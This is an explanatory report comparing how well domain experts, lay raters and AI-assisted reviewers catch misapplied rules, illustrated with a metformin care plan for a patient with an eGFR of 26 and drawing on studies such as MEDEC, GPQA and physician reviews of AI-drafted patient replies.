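# Who best catches misapplied rules in specialised cases: domain experts, lay raters or AI-assisted reviewers

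## What is a misapplied rule, and how is catching one measured?

Medicine, law and engineering depend on general rules, such as dosing limits, filing deadlines and load tables. People write these rules with ordinary cases in mind. A *misapplied rule* is a generally valid rule that someone applies to a case that falls outside its scope, falls under one of its exceptions, or doesn't meet one of its required conditions.

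A misapplied rule might be caught by people trained in the field, people without that training, or either group with help from an AI system. The choice between them matters more now that AI systems write care plans, legal filings and code by following written rules. Developers train these systems partly on human judgements of their output, so a rater who overlooks a misapplied rule during training rewards the error. Institutions then rely on human review to catch the errors that remain. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) found that the rules on AI-assisted filings in New York's courts treat careful human review as sufficient protection, although nobody has the error rates that would show how well it works.

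The example used throughout is an invented patient, a woman of 71 with type 2 diabetes who has taken metformin, a standard drug for lowering blood sugar, for years. As she leaves hospital, an AI system writes a care plan that continues metformin at 1,000 mg twice a day. That is correct for most patients like her, and the dose is below the daily maximum of 2,550 mg. But last week's blood test put her estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood, at 26. A-S Medication Solutions' version of the official US label, *Metformin Hydrochloride Tablets* (2026), forbids the drug below an eGFR of 30 mL/min/1.73 m² and instructs prescribers to stop it if a patient's eGFR later falls below that level. The kidneys excrete metformin, so when they fail, the drug can accumulate and raise the risk of lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that has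 killed patients.

Under the label's other thresholds, a patient with an eGFR of 38 should not start metformin, but if she already takes it, her prescriber should weigh the benefit against the risk. A patient with an eGFR of 52 can normally keep taking it but must stop at or before a scan that uses iodinated contrast dye. These are *edge cases*, meaning cases near the boundary of a rule, where an exception or an unusual fact decides the outcome.

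### Invented facts and bad rules

If the AI had written that the patient's eGFR was 62, anyone with the laboratory sheet could refute that invented fact, even without medical training. The plan that continues metformin at an eGFR of 26 may contain no false statement. The error is in how it applies a true rule to a patient with that eGFR, which the plan may not even mention.

Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, made a similar distinction in law. They examined 120 chains of reasoning that four language models, all since superseded, had produced on questions of US civil procedure. Their category of "misinterpretation" includes applying a legal rule wrongly or incompletely, while "factual hallucination" covers material that contradicts the scenario or has no basis in it. The distinction is hard to apply. When they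 asked another model to label the errors, it often labelled misinterpretations as hallucination or irrelevance, and vice versa.

Williams separates errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation, which a reviewer can check against the record, from errors of omission, such as a controlling authority that the draft leaves out. Nothing in the text points to an omission, so the reviewer has to redo the work to find it. The metformin error falls somewhere between the two, because the wrong line is in the text but the evidence against it is in the laboratory results.

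A misapplied rule is also different from a bad rule. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason distinguishes three rule-based mistakes. People misapply a normally good rule when they miss signs that it doesn't fit the case, as when a family doctor in a flu epidemic fails to see that a feverish child has meningitis. They apply a bad rule, as did the technician before the Clapham rail disaster who habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them. The third mistake is failing to apply a good rule.

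Metformin labels used to warn against the drug in some patients with reduced kidney function, based on blood creatinine alone. In April 2016 the US drug regulator, the FDA (2016), concluded from published studies that patients with mild impairment, and some with moderate impairment, could take metformin safely. It required new labels and recommended measuring kidney function by eGFR, which also accounts for characteristics such as age and sex. A doctor who withheld metformin from a mildly impaired patient in 2015 may have been following the label correctly, but one who does so today because of the old warning is applying a rule that has lapsed.

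*Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, puts misapplied good rules and bad rules under one heading, with drills and decision aids among the remedies. Grouping them is reasonable for someone planning to prevent both, but the difference matters to a reviewer. A misapplied rule shows up on a close reading of one case, while it took studies of many patients to show that the old kidney warning was too broad.

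Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, a work of legal philosophy, argues that sound rules misfit some cases because every rule is a generalisation with a purpose behind it. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to ensure that drivers are responsible, but it admits some reckless seventeen-year-olds and excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule, read literally, excludes a well-behaved guide dog. Even a rule that seems to match its purpose exactly can fail in circumstances its makers never imagined.

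Schauer's guide dog example also shows a weakness in the definition. The metformin exception is on the label, so continuing the drug at an eGFR of 26 is a misapplication on any reading. The restaurant's exception is unwritten, so whether the waiter misapplies the rule depends on whether he may follow its purpose rather than its words. Schauer argues that a rule that really binds gives a reason to follow it even where it produces the wrong result. Unwritten exceptions are one source of dispute over the *reference answer*, the answer that a study treats as correct when it scores reviewers.

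### Four steps to a catch

To catch the metformin error, a reviewer has to complete four steps:

1. Know the rule: metformin is an appropriate drug for type 2 diabetes, and a patient who does well on it normally continues.
2. Know the exception: below an eGFR of 30, the patient must stop.
3. Notice the fact that triggers the exception: this patient's eGFR is 26.
4. Act on it: flag the line, or strike it out.

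The list is a way to sort failures, not an established theory of how people review, and real reviewers may well combine the steps or take them out of order. It is useful because the same miss can have different causes. Someone without medical training may read "eGFR 26" and not know what it means. A kidney specialist knows the threshold but may never open the laboratory page. A nurse may see the value and understand it, but say nothing because she assumes the doctor has already considered it.

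Reason gives two similar examples. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease makes a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't adjust the dose because he doesn't know that kidney disease requires it makes a knowledge-based mistake. Teaching this requirement would help the second doctor but probably not the first.

Reason's account of missed signals is most useful for the third step. He lists lack of training, interruption, tiredness, hurry, not expecting a problem in that place, and finding one defect while missing another beside it. He adds that people who lack information fall back on whatever response is frequent and familiar in the context. "Continue metformin" is such a response. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* lists "first exceptions", "informational overload" and "rule strength"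 under the misapplication of good rules, and all three plausibly apply to a busy ward where the usual instruction has been right many times in a row.

A reviewer who completes each of the four steps 90% of the time, given that she has completed those before it, catches about 66% of the errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A screen that always displayed the rule and its exception would make the first two steps certain and raise her catch rate to 81%. It would not help a reviewer who already knew the label but did not look at the blood test. If a study records only whether reviewers flagged the plan, readers cannot tell which step a reviewer missed.

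### The reviewers and the baseline

A *domain expert*, or "expert" for short, is a person trained and practising in the field the case belongs to. For the care plan, that means a physician or a clinical pharmacist. A *lay rater* is a person without training in that field, however able or educated. Lay raters therefore include a professor of contract law reviewing the care plan and a pharmacist reviewing a lease. An *AI-assisted reviewer* is an expert or a lay rater who sees AI output about the case before deciding.

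That output comes in two main kinds. A *critique* is AI-written text that points to possible faults, such as a note that the plan continues metformin and that the latest eGFR was 26. A *recommendation* is a verdict, such as "medication list: satisfied", with or without reasons. The critique above helps with the third step and leaves the decision to the reviewer, but a wrong recommendation gives the reviewer a reason to stop looking.

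*AI alone* is the AI system's verdict with no human involved. AI-assisted reviewers ought to be compared with this baseline, because doing better than unaided people does not show that the reviewers added anything to the AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which human-AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the human and the AI working separately.

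### Counting catches and false alarms

Three measures describe how well a reviewer catches errors:

- The *detection rate*, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of real errors that the reviewer flags.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly flags.
- *Precision* is the share of the reviewer's flags that point to real errors.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 care plans, 50 contain a misapplied rule. The reviewer has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

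| | 50 wrong plans | 950 correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags the plan | 40 | about 48 |
| Reviewer passes the plan | 10 | about 902 |

She raises about 88 flags, and 40 of them are real catches, so her precision is about 46%. Although she wrongly flags only one correct plan in twenty, more than half of her flags are false alarms because correct plans outnumber wrong ones nineteen to one. A doctor who keeps checking sound prescriptions may start to ignore the flags. Reason notes that false alarms erode operators' trust in their warning systems.

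Plain accuracy, the share of all plans that the reviewer judges correctly, doesn't show most of this. She finds four errors in five, and her accuracy is about 94%. A colleague who passes every plan unread finds no errors but scores 95%. When errors are rare, accuracy mostly measures how seldom a reviewer wrongly flags correct work.

Precision has a weakness too, because it depends on how common errors are. If half of the 1,000 plans are wrong, the same reviewer, with the same two rates, makes 400 catches and 25 false alarms, so her precision is 94%. If only 10 plans are wrong, it drops to about 14%. Experimenters often need many errors to get a usable result from a short session, so the precision they report may not carry over to a clinic or law office where errors are rare. The detection rate stays the same in this arithmetic, though real reviewers may grow less watchful when they seldom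 find errors.

All of these figures also require knowing how many errors there were. A researcher can count the errors in a closed set of documents, but a freshly generated brief or care plan has no known total, as Williams points out, and omissions are especially hard to count. Studies can avoid this problem by using *planted errors*, which the experimenters insert themselves so that they know where each one is.

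### Splitting accuracy by whether the AI was right

When a reviewer decides with AI advice in view, one more calculation separates two very different skills. Let *p* be the AI's own accuracy. Then:

accuracy = *p* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

If we treat each of the 1,000 care plans as the AI's answer, *p* is 0.95. The reviewer's accuracy when the AI is right is the share of correct plans she leaves alone, 95%. Her accuracy when the AI is wrong is her detection rate, 80%. The formula gives 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80, which is the 94% found above. Each catch corrects an error and each false alarm adds one, so she beats the AI alone only if her catches outnumber her false alarms, meaning her precision exceeds 50%. At a detection rate of 80%, that requires a false alarm rate below about 4.2%. This calculation counts both kinds of mistake equally,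 which few clinicians would accept when a false alarm leads to an unnecessary phone call and a missed error may lead to lactic acidosis.

The experiment by Mishra, Holstein and co-authors shows why the split is needed. They asked 240 people to judge whether used-car asking prices were reasonable. All had experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. Every participant saw advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with written explanations. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second, so the richer display appeared to help.

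| | Verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| AI alone | 75% | 75% |

People in the second group followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Because it was right three times in four, this raised their overall accuracy. The evidence for that gain is firmer than the evidence for the drop in catches from 43.8% to 35.4%. The drop is suggestive at most, because a test across all four groups in the experiment did not detect a difference on the cases where the AI was wrong. There is no sign that the richer display helped anyone spot the AI's errors, and every group would have done better by accepting all of the advice.

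In this report, *over-reliance* means accepting a wrong AI output that the reviewer would have rejected unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a similarly narrow test: the person's first answer was right, the AI's advice was wrong, and the person switched. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses the word more broadly for any acceptance of incorrect AI advice. The narrower sense is more useful for judging AI help because it excludes people who would have erred anyway, such as a lay rater who passes the metformin line without ever having heard of eGFR. The second group in the car experiment accepted the remaining 64.6% of wrong advice, but the experiment recorded no judgements without AI advice, so we cannot tell which people the advice misled and which would have misjudged the car anyway. Telling them apart requires either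 a first answer given before the AI output appears, which also protects that answer from *anchoring* (the pull of a suggestion seen first), or a comparison group that never sees the output.

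## How many errors do domain experts catch on their own?

Experts reviewing without AI advice have caught between a quarter and four fifths of the errors that researchers knew were there. Doctors looking for a single error in a short clinical note caught the highest shares, while physicians answering patients' messages and scientists refereeing whole papers caught the lowest.

Most of these studies were not designed to test misapplied rules. The researchers usually replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and only some of the wrong answers were sound rules applied to the wrong cases. The rates are therefore a rough guide to how often an expert would catch the metformin error.

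### Two doctors and 569 clinical notes

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public set of 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing exactly one error. The error concerns the diagnosis, the next step in managing the patient, the treatment, the choice of drug, or the organism behind an infection.

To plant errors in most of the texts, annotators with medical backgrounds took multiple-choice questions from medical board exams and wrote a wrong option into the patient's story, as if a doctor had chosen it. In one story, a young man collapses while pitching in a baseball game. The altered version gives the diagnosis as aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, although the findings point to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. The other 488 texts are real notes from three University of Washington hospital systems. Medical students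 altered half of these by replacing a medical term with a similar but wrong one, and every replacement had to contradict at least two other passages in the note.

The difference affects the four steps. A reader of the baseball story has to know which disease produces those signs, because the text doesn't explain it. In a hospital note, some of the evidence against the error is elsewhere on the page, just as the eGFR of 26 is in the laboratory results, so the reader mainly has to notice it.

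Two doctors reviewed 569 notes from the test set without knowing which ones contained errors. About 51% of the notes in the test set contain an error, so a reviewer who flagged every note would be right about half the time. Doctor 1 correctly judged whether a note contained an error 79.6% of the time, and Doctor 2 did so 71.6% of the time. On a stricter measure, which also required them to identify the sentence containing the error, both scored about 66%.

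| | Exam-based notes: error or no error | Exam-based notes: right sentence | Hospital notes: error or no error | Hospital notes: right sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 81.3% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 41.8% |
| Doctor 2 | 68.9% | 64.6% | 77.2% | 71.3% |

On about a third of the hospital notes, Doctor 1 correctly reported an error but marked a different sentence from the one the students had altered. The way the students planted the errors may explain some of this, since a reader who notices that two passages conflict still has to work out which one is wrong. A study that recorded only "error" or "no error" would count all of these as catches. On a ward, flagging the wrong line could lead someone to change a correct one.

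Doctor 2 did worse on the exam-based notes, which would fit gaps in knowledge more than lapses of attention, but this is a guess about one of only two doctors.

The doctors did comparatively well on wrong drug choices, the category closest to the metformin error. Doctor 1 caught 80% of them and Doctor 2 caught 82%. For errors in the next step of management, the figures were 83% and 69%. Doctor 2 caught only 43% of the wrong organisms, but that figure is unreliable because the whole test set contains just 18 of them.

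One management case looks very much like a misapplied rule. A 50-year-old woman has a month of fatigue, heartburn, pale skin and a low haemoglobin, and the note records a test for hidden blood in her stool. According to the reference answer, her doctor should have referred her for an endoscopy. The error is easy to miss because a stool test can be a sensible step for an anaemic patient. Doctor 2 passed the note as correct. Doctor 1 flagged a different problem, that the patient was due a human papillomavirus test after an earlier cervical biopsy.

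*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) reports that both doctors reviewed 242 of the notes and agreed on whether there was an error in 69.0% of them. In the other 31%, exactly one doctor must have matched the reference answer. A second reader could therefore correct many of the first reader's mistakes, if someone could tell which of them was right.

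Two doctors are a very small sample, and because the notes came from many specialties, some cases were probably outside their fields. Board exams also favour textbook presentations, and the rates may not apply to rare diseases.

### AI alone on the same notes

In tests that Ben Abacha and colleagues ran in late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model at telling wrong notes from correct ones, scoring 70.2%, just below Doctor 2. Ahmed and colleagues later reached 72.9% with GPT-4.1 and 74.1% with GPT-5. Their prompts included each note's ten most similar notes from the training set, with answers, which the doctors did not have.

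GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and newer ones may well do better. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) covers models up to GPT-5.2 and includes the exam-based MEDEC notes among its 30 medical tests. But it ranks models by how often each one outperforms the others across many tests, and that ranking can't be compared with a doctor's accuracy.

GPT-5's accuracy falls between the two doctors', but its errors are very different from theirs. Both papers report detection rates for each type of error, and combining these with overall accuracy gives a false alarm rate.

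| | Accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | about 81% | about 22% |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | about 71% | about 28% |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 95% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 with similar notes | 72.9% | 67% | 21% |
| GPT-5 with similar notes | 74.1% | 95% | 48% |

The doctors' figures are estimates that assume the notes each doctor saw had the same mix of errors as the full test set. The calculation can be checked for GPT-4.1, because Ahmed and colleagues publish its false alarm rate, and the calculated rate matches it.

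GPT-5 missed about one error in twenty, far fewer than either doctor, but it also flagged almost half of the correct notes. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 notes contained an error, Doctor 1 would catch about 40 errors and wrongly flag about 210 correct notes, for a precision of 16%. GPT-5 would catch about 47 and wrongly flag about 456, for a precision of 9%. Few hospitals would accept either result, though a doctor who knew that errors were rare would presumably flag far fewer notes.

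### Pairs of notes that differ in one sentence

In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) propose a test that pairs each wrong clinical note with a correct version that differs in a single sentence. They show the model one note at a time and count a success only if it flags the wrong note and accepts the correct one, so no reviewer can pass the test by favouring one answer.

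If a reviewer's judgements of the two notes are independent of each other, the expected success rate is simple to calculate:

success on pairs = detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate)

A reviewer who tosses a coin for every note succeeds on 25% of pairs (0.5 × 0.5). A reviewer who flags every note has a perfect detection rate but succeeds on no pairs. If half the notes are wrong, that reviewer still scores 0.67 out of 1 on F1, a common measure that combines precision with the detection rate.

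Zhang and Beheshti ran 15 models small enough for a hospital to host on its own computers. They used notes from MEDEC, the English and Chinese parts of *MedErrBench* (2026), and a Japanese set. MedErrBench, one of MEDEC's successors, has 2,506 texts in three languages. *MedGuards* (2026) describes it as covering ten types of error, including misread laboratory values.

Thirteen of the 15 models averaged below 25%, which is worse than tossing a coin, and the best averaged 28.0%. Gemma 3-4B, a small model, caught 94.2% of the errors but cleared only 7.2% of the correct notes, and it succeeded on 4.6% of pairs. On the MEDEC notes, the three models with the highest F1 scores had the three lowest success rates on pairs.

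GPT-5 mini, the one commercial model tested, scored 42.3% on the MEDEC pairs, much better than the others but still failing on more than half. Hospitals can buy stronger models than any in this test, so the result for the 15 small models is more a warning about the scoring method than a judgment of AI.

Zhang and Beheshti also asked the models to quote their evidence. On the MEDEC pairs where a model flagged both notes, it quoted the planted error from the incorrect note about 70% of the time. In 38% of these pairs, on average, it also quoted the corresponding sentence from the correct note and called that an error. The models often found the decisive line but could not tell whether it was right. A human reviewer could fail in the same way by querying the metformin line on every chart, whether or not it was correct.

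No doctors took the paired test. At the rates in the table above, Doctor 1 would succeed on about 63% of pairs and Doctor 2 on about 51%, if each doctor judged the two notes in a pair independently. The true figures might be lower, because every model in the main test fell short of its own expected rate. This is probably because the two notes share nearly all their text, so whatever makes a reader suspicious of one is usually present in the other.

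In these pairs, the patient stays the same and the doctor's conclusion changes. Changing the patient and keeping the conclusion would be a better test for misapplied rules. For example, the line "continue metformin 1,000 mg twice a day" could stay while the eGFR changes from 62 to 26. A reviewer who flags both versions, or neither, has not used the eGFR.

### Faulty replies in the inbox

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) describes a study closer to ordinary work than MEDEC, whose doctors knew that their job was to find errors. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. The AI system did not assess whether the drafts were correct, so the physicians had to find the errors unaided.

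*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of the study, reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, which is a detection rate of 25% to 35% for each faulty draft. Three quarters of the physicians nonetheless considered the drafts safe to use.

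Physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, or about seven to nine physicians for each draft. More than that missed the error, so several must have edited the draft without correcting it. These physicians had evidently read at least part of the text, so their misses can't be explained by sending the draft unread.

Some of the planted faults were wrong statements and others were harmful omissions. If the woman with failing kidneys wrote in about an upset stomach, telling her to keep taking her metformin would be a wrong statement, while giving her sound advice about diet without mentioning her kidneys or medication would be an omission.

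*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, agrees with Williams that omissions may be particularly difficult to catch. Biro and colleagues' results can't show how much harder they are, because four faulty drafts are too few to rank the two kinds of fault. Neither kind was easy to catch, since at least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft.

More encouragingly, the same review reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Perhaps misheard words are easier to catch because they tend to look out of place, whereas plausible but wrong medical advice does not. If so, the metformin line would be harder to catch, because it is much more like the advice than like a misheard word.

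It's not clear how often errors like these go uncaught in practice. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system, staff used only 19.4% of the AI drafts. The system also drafted replies to many messages that nobody answered, so this figure doesn't show that staff found faults in the rest. However, Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports on a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 real patient-physician conversations in which AI drafts relied on irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

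### Errors planted in research papers

Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested reviewers for the *BMJ* by sending them three reports of randomised trials, each with nine major and five minor errors inserted. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, they also removed the original authors' names and other identifying details so that the reviewers could not rely on anyone's reputation.

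*Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of scientific publishing, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper and found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. That is a detection rate of 29% to 33%, about the same as the physicians' rate with their faulty drafts. The sample was much larger than in either of the medical studies, so a few poor reviewers are unlikely to explain the low rate.

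Reviewers who miss most of a paper's errors may still find enough to reject it. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of finding each error, and the chances are independent, the probability of finding at least one of nine is 1 − 0.71⁹, or about 95%. A reviewer who finds two serious flaws may recommend rejection and see no reason to list seven more. But the reviewers varied too much for the 95% estimate to hold exactly. On the paper with the lowest average, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors, where independent chances would give about 1.4. Some reviewers were clearly much better than others, so more than 5% must have found nothing.

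A care plan doesn't have this safety margin, because it may contain only one serious error. A reviewer who corrects a spelling mistake and a wrong date hasn't helped the patient if the metformin line stays in. Reason's point about finding one defect and missing another next to it applies here.

Reviewers do no better with faults that arise naturally. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. These deficiencies are omissions, such as not stating how the researchers assigned patients to treatments.

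A checklist seems to help with this sort of fault. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained early-career reviewers using an online tool based on the standard reporting checklist for trials detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. The tool supplied the rule and showed reviewers where to look, which covers most of the first three steps, and having the list mattered more than seniority. A checklist may not help as much with an exception that nobody has thought to include.

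The evidence for training alone is weaker. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and finds no effect of training on the quality of their reports. The trials' results were inconsistent and the pooled estimate was imprecise, so a modest benefit remains possible.

### Time pressure and the expectation that a text is sound

Reading too fast can't be the main reason peer reviewers miss errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools four trials, including a *BMJ* trial of reviewer training in which reviewers spent an average of 109 to 117 minutes on each manuscript. Reviewers for the same journal missed about two thirds of the major errors that Schroter and colleagues had planted. Time pressure is a more plausible explanation for errors missed in a physician's inbox, where there are many messages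 to clear and sending a draft takes less effort than rewriting it. However, none of these studies varied the time allowed, so they did not measure its effect.

An explanation based on what reviewers expect fits the medical results better. The MEDEC doctors were looking for errors in a set where half the notes had one, and they caught roughly 70% to 80%. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study were answering patients, and 14 of their 18 drafts were sound. They caught about a third of the errors. Someone who has just read several good replies has some reason to trust the next one. But the two groups also reviewed different texts with different errors, which may explain part of the gap.

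This explanation doesn't fit peer reviewers well, because their job is to look for faults and they still caught only about a third. But they had much more to search. A MEDEC note is short, has one sentence per line and contains at most one error, while a trial report runs to many pages and can be wrong in its design, analysis or conclusions. Expecting an error doesn't help readers much if they don't know what kind to look for.

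The fourth step, acting on what one has noticed, also varied between the studies. The MEDEC doctors had to record a verdict on every note, so they were unlikely to notice an error without reporting it. But a physician who has some doubt about a draft can send it anyway, and a peer reviewer can leave a flaw out of the report because other flaws seem worse. Some of the misses in the inbox and in peer review may therefore be errors that the expert noticed but didn't act on, and counting flags can't distinguish these from errors that the expert didn't notice.

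For the woman with the eGFR of 26, much may depend on what the hospital asks its reviewer to do. Like the MEDEC doctors, a pharmacist asked to check each drug against the latest blood tests has a narrow question and a short list of lines to check. A physician who countersigns the whole discharge plan at the end of a shift is closer to the physicians with their inboxes, and would probably catch fewer than four errors in five.

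## What do experts see that unaided lay raters miss?

Experts have an advantage that looking up facts doesn't remove. On hard science questions, able outsiders with web access got about half as many right as people in the field. Similarly, a careful lay rater can read the discharge plan of the woman with the eGFR of 26 and look up metformin, but may still miss errors that a pharmacist would catch. Lay raters seem to do much better when they are given a short rule in plain words. Some of the remaining disagreement is about how to interpret the rule, and experts aren't always the ones who notice that it doesn't fit the case.

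### Skilled outsiders with a search engine

In *GPQA*, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) set out to collect science questions that a clever person could not answer by searching the web. They hired people who had or were working towards PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry to write four-option multiple-choice questions in their own fields. A second expert in the field tried each question and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third expert tried the new version. Three outsiders then tried it. Writers earned bonuses when the experts answered correctly and when the outsiders failed.

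The outsiders were specialists in other fields, so a physicist might get a question on organic chemistry. They could use any website, but not AI assistants, and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Few lay raters are as able or as patient, yet these outsiders answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 65% for the experts.

Blind guessing would score 25%, so the gap is wider than it looks. If a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, then:

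score = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

This formula puts the share of answers known at about 12% for the outsiders and 53% for the experts. It is crude, because people can often rule out an option or two, and a tempting wrong option can pull a guesser's score below 25%. Even so, half an hour of searching per question evidently helped the outsiders very little.

The most likely reason is that a search only helps people who know what to search for and can tell whether the result applies. The question writers aimed for questions whose answers were not on a web page. An outsider can find the general principle without knowing whether it holds for the molecule in the question, and so can miss that a rule has been misapplied. The scores alone can't confirm this explanation, but it fits an older account of professional judgement. *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reviews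 research that treats expertise largely as pattern recognition. On this account, strong chess players recognise positions that resemble ones they have learned to value, rather than calculating further ahead than others. A doctor matches symptoms to remembered types of disease, and without a plausible first guess she is unlikely to order the tests that would settle the diagnosis.

A lay rater who searches for "metformin 1,000 mg twice a day" will learn that the dose is normal and may stop there. Searching for "metformin eGFR 26" brings up the warning in seconds, but only someone who already suspects that kidney function matters would include the eGFR.

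*The Journey to Comprehensibility*, an article on court forms, cites scholars who argue that plain language won't make a lay reader competent in law. Legal texts often leave the links between rules unstated, and it takes training to recognise which legal concept fits a situation. A tenant may understand every word of a notice rule but not know that a different statute suspends it.

Rein and colleagues paid question writers to make the gap between experts and lay people large, so the 31-point gap in GPQA is not an estimate of the usual one. Their participants also chose among answers, whereas a reviewer has to judge an answer that someone else has given. Even if one discounts the clear mistakes that the experts recognised once they had seen the intended answer, their score rises only to 74%.

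Both figures are human baselines from 2023, and AI alone has since passed them. The best GPT-4 set-up in the original paper scored 39%, but developers now report scores above 90% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset. These scores don't show whether a lay rater who consults such a model does as well as the model, because the lay rater still has to know when to believe it.

### How lay readers judge medical answers

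Unlike the GPQA outsiders, who could tell that they were struggling, a person who reads a fluent answer to a medical question may not feel any difficulty. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 patient questions, with doctors' replies, from the telemedicine site HealthTap. They generated a second set of replies with GPT-3, an early language model. Four practising physicians judged whether each AI reply was accurate, answering yes, maybe or no. Their combined grades put 56% of the AI replies in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group.

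In one experiment, 96 people recruited online each read ten questions, with one reply to each question. The replies were drawn from 30 by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI replies and 30 low-accuracy AI replies. Nobody told the participants whether a doctor or an AI had written each reply.

| | Called valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-accuracy AI replies | 95% | 4.26 | 4.58 |
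| Low-accuracy AI replies | 87% | 4.06 | 4.48 |
| Doctors' replies | 81% | 3.85 | 3.97 |

If we count "not valid" as a flag, the lay readers flagged 13% of the low-accuracy replies, 5% of the high-accuracy ones and 19% of the doctors' replies. In a set with equal numbers of all three, and with every doctor's reply counted as correct, their precision would be about 35%, compared with 33% for flagging at random.

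The three columns rank the replies in the same order. The readers may have mistaken clarity for correctness, though three averages aren't enough to prove it. This is plausible because many of the doctors wrote in a hurry, with typing errors and clipped sentences, while the AI replies were smooth whether or not they were right. The three kinds of reply didn't differ significantly in word count, so length can't explain the pattern. In a separate experiment, 98 people tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written each reply, and were right about half the time.

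In one of the published questions, a patient asks whether lung reduction surgery will fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor answers no, because the condition usually comes from a collapsed lung and is treated with a drainage tube. The AI reply says the surgery may help but is not guaranteed to. Surgeons do reduce lung volume in some patients with emphysema, the chronic lung disease, but that disease shares little with subcutaneous emphysema except the name. The cautious wording makes the AI reply sound responsible, and a reader who doesn't know that these are two conditions has no reason to doubt it.

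The "low accuracy" group includes replies that received three votes of "maybe" and one of "yes", so a lay reader who called such a reply valid may not have been badly wrong. The physicians who graded the AI replies apparently also knew that an AI had written them, which seems to have affected their grades. When Shekar and colleagues had other physicians rate AI and doctors' replies without naming the source, the accuracy ratings did not differ significantly. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI replies lower. Some of what looks like experts detecting errors may therefore be distrust of AI, which would lead them to reject some good replies along with the bad ones.

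The experiment can't measure an expert advantage directly, because the physicians' own grades were the reference answer. It does show that lay approval is a poor indicator of whether a medical reply is sound. Shekar and colleagues expect the same to hold for newer models, because these still produce some false answers in convincing prose. But they tested only GPT-3, and later models get many more of these questions right.

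### Shoes on a clean floor

In medicine, a lay rater who approves the metformin line has missed something. But when the rule is legal or social, an expert and a lay person can both see every relevant fact and still disagree about whether someone broke it.

Psychologists study how people apply rules by separating a rule's text from its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a typical example, a ban on shoes in an apartment whose owner wants to keep the floor clean. Someone wearing dirty boots violates both the text and the purpose, and someone with clean bare feet violates neither. The informative cases are those where a guest violates only one. A guest in new shoes straight from the box breaks the text but keeps the floor clean, while a guest with muddy bare feet obeys the text but dirties the floor. Across these experiments, people use both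 text and purpose to decide whether someone broke the rule.

*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen et al., 2022) reports a survey experiment in 15 countries and a follow-up coordination game, with 5,794 participants in all. People generally relied more on the letter of a rule than on its spirit, but how strongly they did so varied a good deal between countries, because moral judgements of the act influenced people more in some countries than in others. Legal experts held to the letter more firmly than lay people did, even when, according to a summary by Universiteit Leiden (2022), the literal reading conflicted with their own moral view of the act.

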